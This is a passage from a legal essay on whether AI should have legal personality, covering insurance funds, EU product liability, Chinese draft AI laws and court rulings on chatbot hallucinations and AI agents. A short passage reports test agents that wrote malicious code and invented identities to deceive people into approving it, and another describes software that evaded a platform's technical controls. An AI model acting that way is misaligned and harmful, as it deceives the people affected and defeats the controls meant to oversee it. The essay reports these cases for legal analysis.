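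Of the articles by Shi, Feng Jie, Feng Jue, Wang and Wang, and Li and colleagues, only Shi's cites Chen's writing on legal personality, and it cites only that joint article. Wang and Wang do cite a book that Chen helped to translate. In 2019 Feng Jie found only two published articles, a master's thesis and four conference papers directly on the question, and Chen's 2018 article was not among them. The resemblance between Chen's legal fiction and later ones is therefore no evidence that he influenced them. Several people could easily have had the idea independently, because lawyers have long explained companies as fictions.

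### Where the robot's money would come from

Feng Jue (2020), in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, a paper on the assets available to pay for accidents with self-driving cars, argued that the burden of proof is on those who want to treat robots as fictional persons. If they defend the fiction as useful, they have to show that it is needed and that it works. Feng Jue thought they had so far only compared robots with companies. Placing the burden on them seems fair, because the law already has ways of making people pay for what their machines do.

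The target was a proposal by Xu Zhongyuan, also from 2019. The manufacturer, developer and driver of a smart car would set up a fund to pay for its accidents, and the law would recognise the car as a person for this purpose.

Suppose there are a thousand such cars, and each year an unpredictable one of them does a million yuan of damage. With ordinary insurance, leaving aside the insurer's costs, each owner pays 1,000 yuan a year and the victim gets the full million. If each car has to rely on its own fund, every fund must hold a million yuan to protect the victim equally well, which locks up a billion yuan to cover a yearly loss of one million. If each fund holds only 1,000 yuan, the victim gets only 1,000 yuan.

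Feng Jue's main point is that a company pools scattered money and puts it to work, which can benefit society more than it disadvantages creditors, who can't touch the shareholders' other property. A separate fund for each car scatters money that would be more useful together, and then leaves it idle. Company law already treats single-owner firms with suspicion, since limited liability brings no such pooling there, and courts may disregard the separation between the firm's property and the owner's. A robot with a small fund and one owner seems similar to such a firm.

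Defenders of legal personality for AI sometimes cite Roman law, under which the head of a household could give a son or a slave property to trade with, and was liable for the resulting debts only up to its value. Feng Jue replies that this property grew and shrank through trade, whereas a self-driving car's fund is only held in case of an accident. This objection is convincing for cars but less so for software that buys and sells. Feng Jue also notes that scholars had overlooked the European Parliament's condition for electronic personality, which independent dealings with third parties could satisfy. The objection therefore leaves some room for a legal fiction of personality limited to trading, which is one of the situations Chen might have had in mind.

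Shi's scheme avoids the waste because its starting asset is an insurance policy, and insurers pool risks. If a payout uses up the money, the scheme allows the owner to insure the robot again. If no insurer will cover it, the robot must stop taking part in civil dealings, and an owner who lets it continue becomes jointly liable for everything it does. This would give insurers a useful power to keep dangerous robots out of circulation.

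But Feng Jie observed that motor and pet insurance work without making the car or the dog a legal subject. A compensation fund doesn't require robots to be legal persons either, since the fund could itself be a legal person and pay victims directly.

Personality could add a limit on liability. If a robot with 2 million yuan of cover and no earnings does 3 million yuan of damage, and the robot alone is liable, the victim is left 1 million yuan short. Wang and Wang would close this gap by making the owner or manager pay whatever the technical person can't, much as the people behind an unincorporated organisation do. This protects the victim, but, as with the guardianship plan, personality then hardly changes who pays. They would also allow a cap on the owner's share, which would leave the victim to bear any loss above the cap.

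A defender could answer that 2 million yuan without a dispute is better than 3 million after years of trying to prove a defect. That is a good argument for compulsory insurance that pays without proof of fault, but a legislature can require such insurance without releasing the manufacturer from the remaining million. Li and colleagues fear that makers and users would welcome that release. They cite a death involving the da Vinci surgical robot that investigators attributed mainly to the doctor's mistakes. In such cases, they write, operators blame the machine while manufacturers look for technical grounds to escape liability. Giving the robot its own legal personality would give both of them another party to blame.

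The other possible source of money is a large shared fund, but Feng Jue doubts that it suits self-driving cars yet. The American fund for vaccine injuries is financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine covers. It works because serious reactions are rare and spread fairly evenly, which makes payments predictable. But a software fault or cyberattack could disable cars across a whole region on the same day, so a fund for self-driving cars would hold more than it needed in most years and nearly run out when people needed it. Feng Jue also worries that replacing liability with a fund too early would remove the pressure on manufacturers to make their cars safer.

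The second worry is more persuasive. Ordinary insurers also struggle with rare, very large losses, but these can be managed in layers, as Feng Jue's example of nuclear power shows. In the United States, an operator must carry 450 million dollars of private insurance for each reactor unit. Further losses are covered by a fund the operators share, and beyond that Congress decides how to cover the rest. Feng Jue points out that reactors, unlike cars, run in closed and tightly regulated surroundings, so the model might not transfer well. Still, it shows that lawmakers can find money for victims of a dangerous technology without making the technology a legal person.

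Chen's legal fiction avoids the problem of a robot's missing assets when the robot is only an agent. If the robot itself is to owe debts, the property test in his article with Peng at least makes assets part of the decision about legal status, although somebody would still have to provide them.

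## Courts, legislation and AI agents since 2020

In 2018 Chen thought that object theories were inadequate for increasingly capable robots, but that AI was still too weak for the subject theories. AI has since become much stronger. Legislators and judges have continued to treat it as a thing, and this has worked better than Chen expected.

### Europe returns to product liability

In October 2020 the European Parliament passed a new resolution on liability for AI, and this time it wrote that AI systems did not need legal personality. It reasoned that the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In 2017 Parliament had feared that nobody could identify the person responsible. It now wanted the operators of high-risk systems to be liable without fault and to carry insurance. The Commission instead proposed a milder directive in 2022 to help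 victims prove fault, and withdrew it in 2025.

In 2024 the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive to replace the one of 1985. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a remote server. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to go on learning after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. To help victims prove their case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is still too complex for the victim to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

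This deals with most of Parliament's complaints from 2017. A cyclist hit by a delivery robot that taught itself its routes can sue the manufacturer without identifying an engineer who made a mistake. The remaining gap is that a manufacturer can generally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and makers of learning machines will surely try that defence. Making the robot an electronic person would close this gap only if someone provided money to compensate the people it injured.

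Chen's complaint that object theories cannot cope therefore now looks mistaken about accidents, at least in Europe. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't follow from any such harm. A user who thinks 3,000 yuan is too much for the care robot to spend on household supplies still has to rely on contract law.

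Some European lawyers also find the category of product too narrow for AI systems. Pizzetti would still classify these systems as products but give the most advanced ones "legal agentivity", a status that reflects their autonomy in legal transactions without treating them as equal to human beings. This proposal is close to Chen's position.

### Draft AI laws in China

China had not enacted a dedicated AI law by September 2026, as the Supreme People's Court (2026) noted when it issued guidance on AI disputes. Chinese academics have drafted such laws, and two prominent drafts give AI no legal status.

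A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the older draft, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft defines AI as automated systems that operate with a degree of autonomy, the feature that started the European debate. It nevertheless holds developers and providers liable when they neglect their duties and their AI infringes someone's rights, unless they can prove that they were not at fault. It also requires that humans be able to supervise and control AI continuously.

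The other draft, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), divides liability among developers, providers and users, and defines all three as individuals or organisations. A provider is liable if it breaches its duties under the law. For "critical AI", which includes the largest general-purpose models, the provider must prove it was not at fault. Users are liable for their own mistakes. If the provider or user has insurance, the victim can claim directly from the insurer, and whoever caused the harm pays any shortfall. That would give many victims a solvent party to sue, which was the main attraction of the electronic person. However, the draft only has the state encourage insurance, so some victims would have no insurer to claim from.

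Under the same draft, only a natural person, a legal person or another legal entity can own the copyright or patent in something made with AI. This rules out a legal fiction in copyright, where Sun Zhanli had expected one to begin. The scholars also planned for artificial general intelligence, which they defined as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields. Chen would have prepared for more capable AI with a legal fiction, but the scholars gave developers more duties. Developers of artificial general intelligence would have to align it with human values, assess its safety regularly and report the results to the authorities.

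Neither draft is binding, and the legislature could still choose differently. Yuan Jiawei and Zhao Peng (2026) report in *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发，专访中国信通院何波* that the State Council's legislative plan of May 2026 calls for faster work on a comprehensive AI law. They interviewed He Bo, who heads the internet law centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute. He told them that people in the field had stopped arguing about whether to legislate and now argued about when to do it and what kind of law to pass. But there was still no general agreement, in theory or in practice, on who should answer for what an AI system does.

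### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

On 29 June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it did not. After the user pasted in the university's own admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026) reported that the user did so, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that ran the chatbot.

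The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed. Sixth Tone reported in *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* that this was the first time a Chinese court had ruled that a developer was not liable for a "hallucination", a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

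The promise was not binding because AI is not a civil subject and so cannot make a declaration of intent (意思表示), the expression of a will to be legally bound that every contract requires. The court also refused to treat the promise as the company's own, partly because an AI system cannot be a company's messenger, agent or representative.

That rejects the agency theory under existing law and, unless the legislature steps in, rules out the most practical use of Chen's fiction. But companies can still be bound by some of what their software offers. According to Li Qiuling (2026), in *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决：承诺无效*, the court said only that the promise did not count as the company's "in the circumstances of the case". This company's chatbot was for answering questions and had not been set up to offer compensation. The E-Commerce Law still binds a firm to the contracts its automated system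 makes, so a shop whose sales chatbot quoted too low a price would probably have a much harder time in court.

The user also claimed damages for the false information. The court classed the chatbot as a service, so the strict rules for defective products did not apply and the user had to show fault. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, but it has no general duty to check every answer. It must also warn users prominently about the system's limits and take the measures usual in the industry to make answers more reliable, and the company had done both. The EU treats software as a product, but that would probably not have helped the user, because the claim was for pure economic loss.

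In another case, a court held the provider liable for an AI hallucination that attributed invented crimes to someone, according to People's Court Daily (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*. Under object theory, the result can therefore depend on what the company did and what kind of harm followed.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of general guidance on how courts should decide AI disputes. According to People's Court Daily, liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise, and there are further rules on AI products and self-driving cars. A person who uses AI to make an invention is its inventor, provided they made a creative contribution to its essential features. The court did not settle questions on which it saw no consensus yet, such as whether copyright protects what AI generates.

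Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained the rule for cars with driver assistance in state broadcaster CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). The driver, the producer and the seller share the compensation according to how far each was responsible, and if a court can't work out the shares, they pay equally. This is a simple solution to the problem that led Parliament to consider electronic persons, but it works only once the victim has established that these parties are liable. That can be hard because, as He Bo pointed out, the owner blames the system, the manufacturer blames the owner for not taking over in time, and neither can easily prove it. Lawyers were therefore discussing whether AI providers should have to prove that their systems were not at fault.

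The Supreme People's Court based its guidance on the Civil Code and other existing statutes. Chen recommended this method, doctrinal interpretation, in 2018. So far it has supported his principle that AI is an object much more than his exceptions to it.

### Agents that can place the order

On 18 May 2026 a customer in Zhenjiang asked an AI app to book a table. The app confirmed the reservation and told the customer to mention its name at the door. The restaurant knew nothing about it, because the app had no way of contacting restaurants, as Zhang Shoukun (2026) reported in *Legal Daily*. The dispute is about misleading a customer rather than whether the app was a legal agent, since no offer reached the restaurant. Zhang Linghan, a law professor interviewed by the newspaper, thought that a platform could not blame hallucination if it had led users to rely unreasonably on the answer.

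Three weeks later Caixin reported that an AI agent in WeChat, China's main messaging app, would be able to complete transactions through other companies' services. Meituan (food delivery), Didi (taxi rides) and Ctrip (travel) were the first to join the trial. AI agents plan and carry out tasks for a user, so they can place the kind of order that Guo imagined for a care robot. Ji Weidong (2026), in *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭*, stressed that an agent can decide for itself which tools to use and when, remember earlier work and learn from its mistakes. Ji described this as a leap from passive tool to "acting subject" (行为主体). The phrase describes what agents do and does not imply that the law should count them as subjects.

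Agents can also do things that nobody asked for. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that, during tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, agents had written malicious code and invented online identities to get people to approve it. Yuan and Zhao reported that the institute described agents deceiving real people without any prompting.

Such systems are hard to call weak in the sense of the Chinese debate, since one agent can now handle many unrelated tasks. Philosophers can still dispute whether such an agent has a will, but Chen's objection to the subject theories has lost much of its factual basis. That alone doesn't make those theories right. If a machine can deceive people on its own initiative, there is more reason to keep its developer liable.

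Agents make the tool rule for contracts more awkward, because the user may type one vague sentence and leave the agent to choose the shop, the product and the price. The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has offered legislatures a way to soften the rule without giving the machine any legal status. Under its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected.

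Under these rules the user would still owe 3,000 yuan for groceries that were good but expensive. If the robot ordered three hundred kettles for a two-room flat, the shop should notice the error and could not insist on payment. This provision addresses much of Chen's criticism of object theory on contracts, where that criticism was strongest, but a model law binds nobody until a country enacts it.

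In April 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court heard an unfair-competition case about an AI program that operated a phone's screen as a person would and so bypassed a platform's technical controls. According to Xie Silin and Zhao Peng (2026), in *当AI开始替你决策，犯错了谁担责？*, the court ordered the developer to stop offering the program for download, to stop using the phone's accessibility functions to evade the controls, and to delete its instructions for doing so. It held that such software needs permission from both the user and the platform. The order did not concern the agent's legal status, but it matters for Chen's legal fiction because even if a statute deemed a care robot to be its user's agent, a shopping platform might still be entitled to exclude it.

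Xie and Zhao also interviewed Zhong Chun, a legal scholar at Jinan University, who opposed using a legal fiction to make AI agents independent civil subjects at this stage. Zhong argued that a party to a contract must understand what its actions mean in law, form an intention for which it can be held responsible, and pay with its own property. Zhong would assign liability according to who controlled the risk. A user who tells an agent to break into someone's account should pay for the damage, but an ordinary user shouldn't pay for a hidden flaw in the model. The firm that offers the agent often bears the most direct responsibility, since it decides which tools the agent can use, whether it can spend money and when it must ask a human.

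Zhong also wanted permissions that expire when a task ends, and spending limits, second confirmations or cooling-off periods for risky operations. These measures would achieve much of what a legal fiction with a spending cap would, and firms could build them into their products without waiting for a statute. They would help less when several agents work together because, as Zhong conceded, each link in the chain may be faulty while nobody sees the whole. This difficulty led Teubner to propose a risk pool.

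Legal scholars and company lawyers discussed AI agents at Tongji University in Shanghai on 6 June 2026. Long Weiqiu of Beihang University treated agents as a form of AI product or service, but wanted their legal attributes clarified and an agent's liability risks separated from those of its underlying model. Liu Yun of Tsinghua University wanted rules on when the law should recognise transactions between agents, and on the legal effect of what they do together. Lin Huanmin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University asked how far agents can lawfully make contracts and what remedies users should have. Huang Daoli, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, proposed giving agents a technical identity, alongside rules on who is legally responsible for them. That would resemble Parliament's register of robots, without electronic personhood. In Fudan University's summary of the day, *AI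 Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026), no speaker calls for making agents legal subjects.

Chen is not among the speakers named there, and it is unclear whether he still holds his 2018 view. The title of the 2026 article under his name, *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?*, raises the worry that an AI law may be out of date as soon as it exists. Anyone who shares that worry has a reason to be wary of legal fictions for AI, because a legislature would have to specify which machines and transactions each fiction covers, and both have changed a great deal since 2018.
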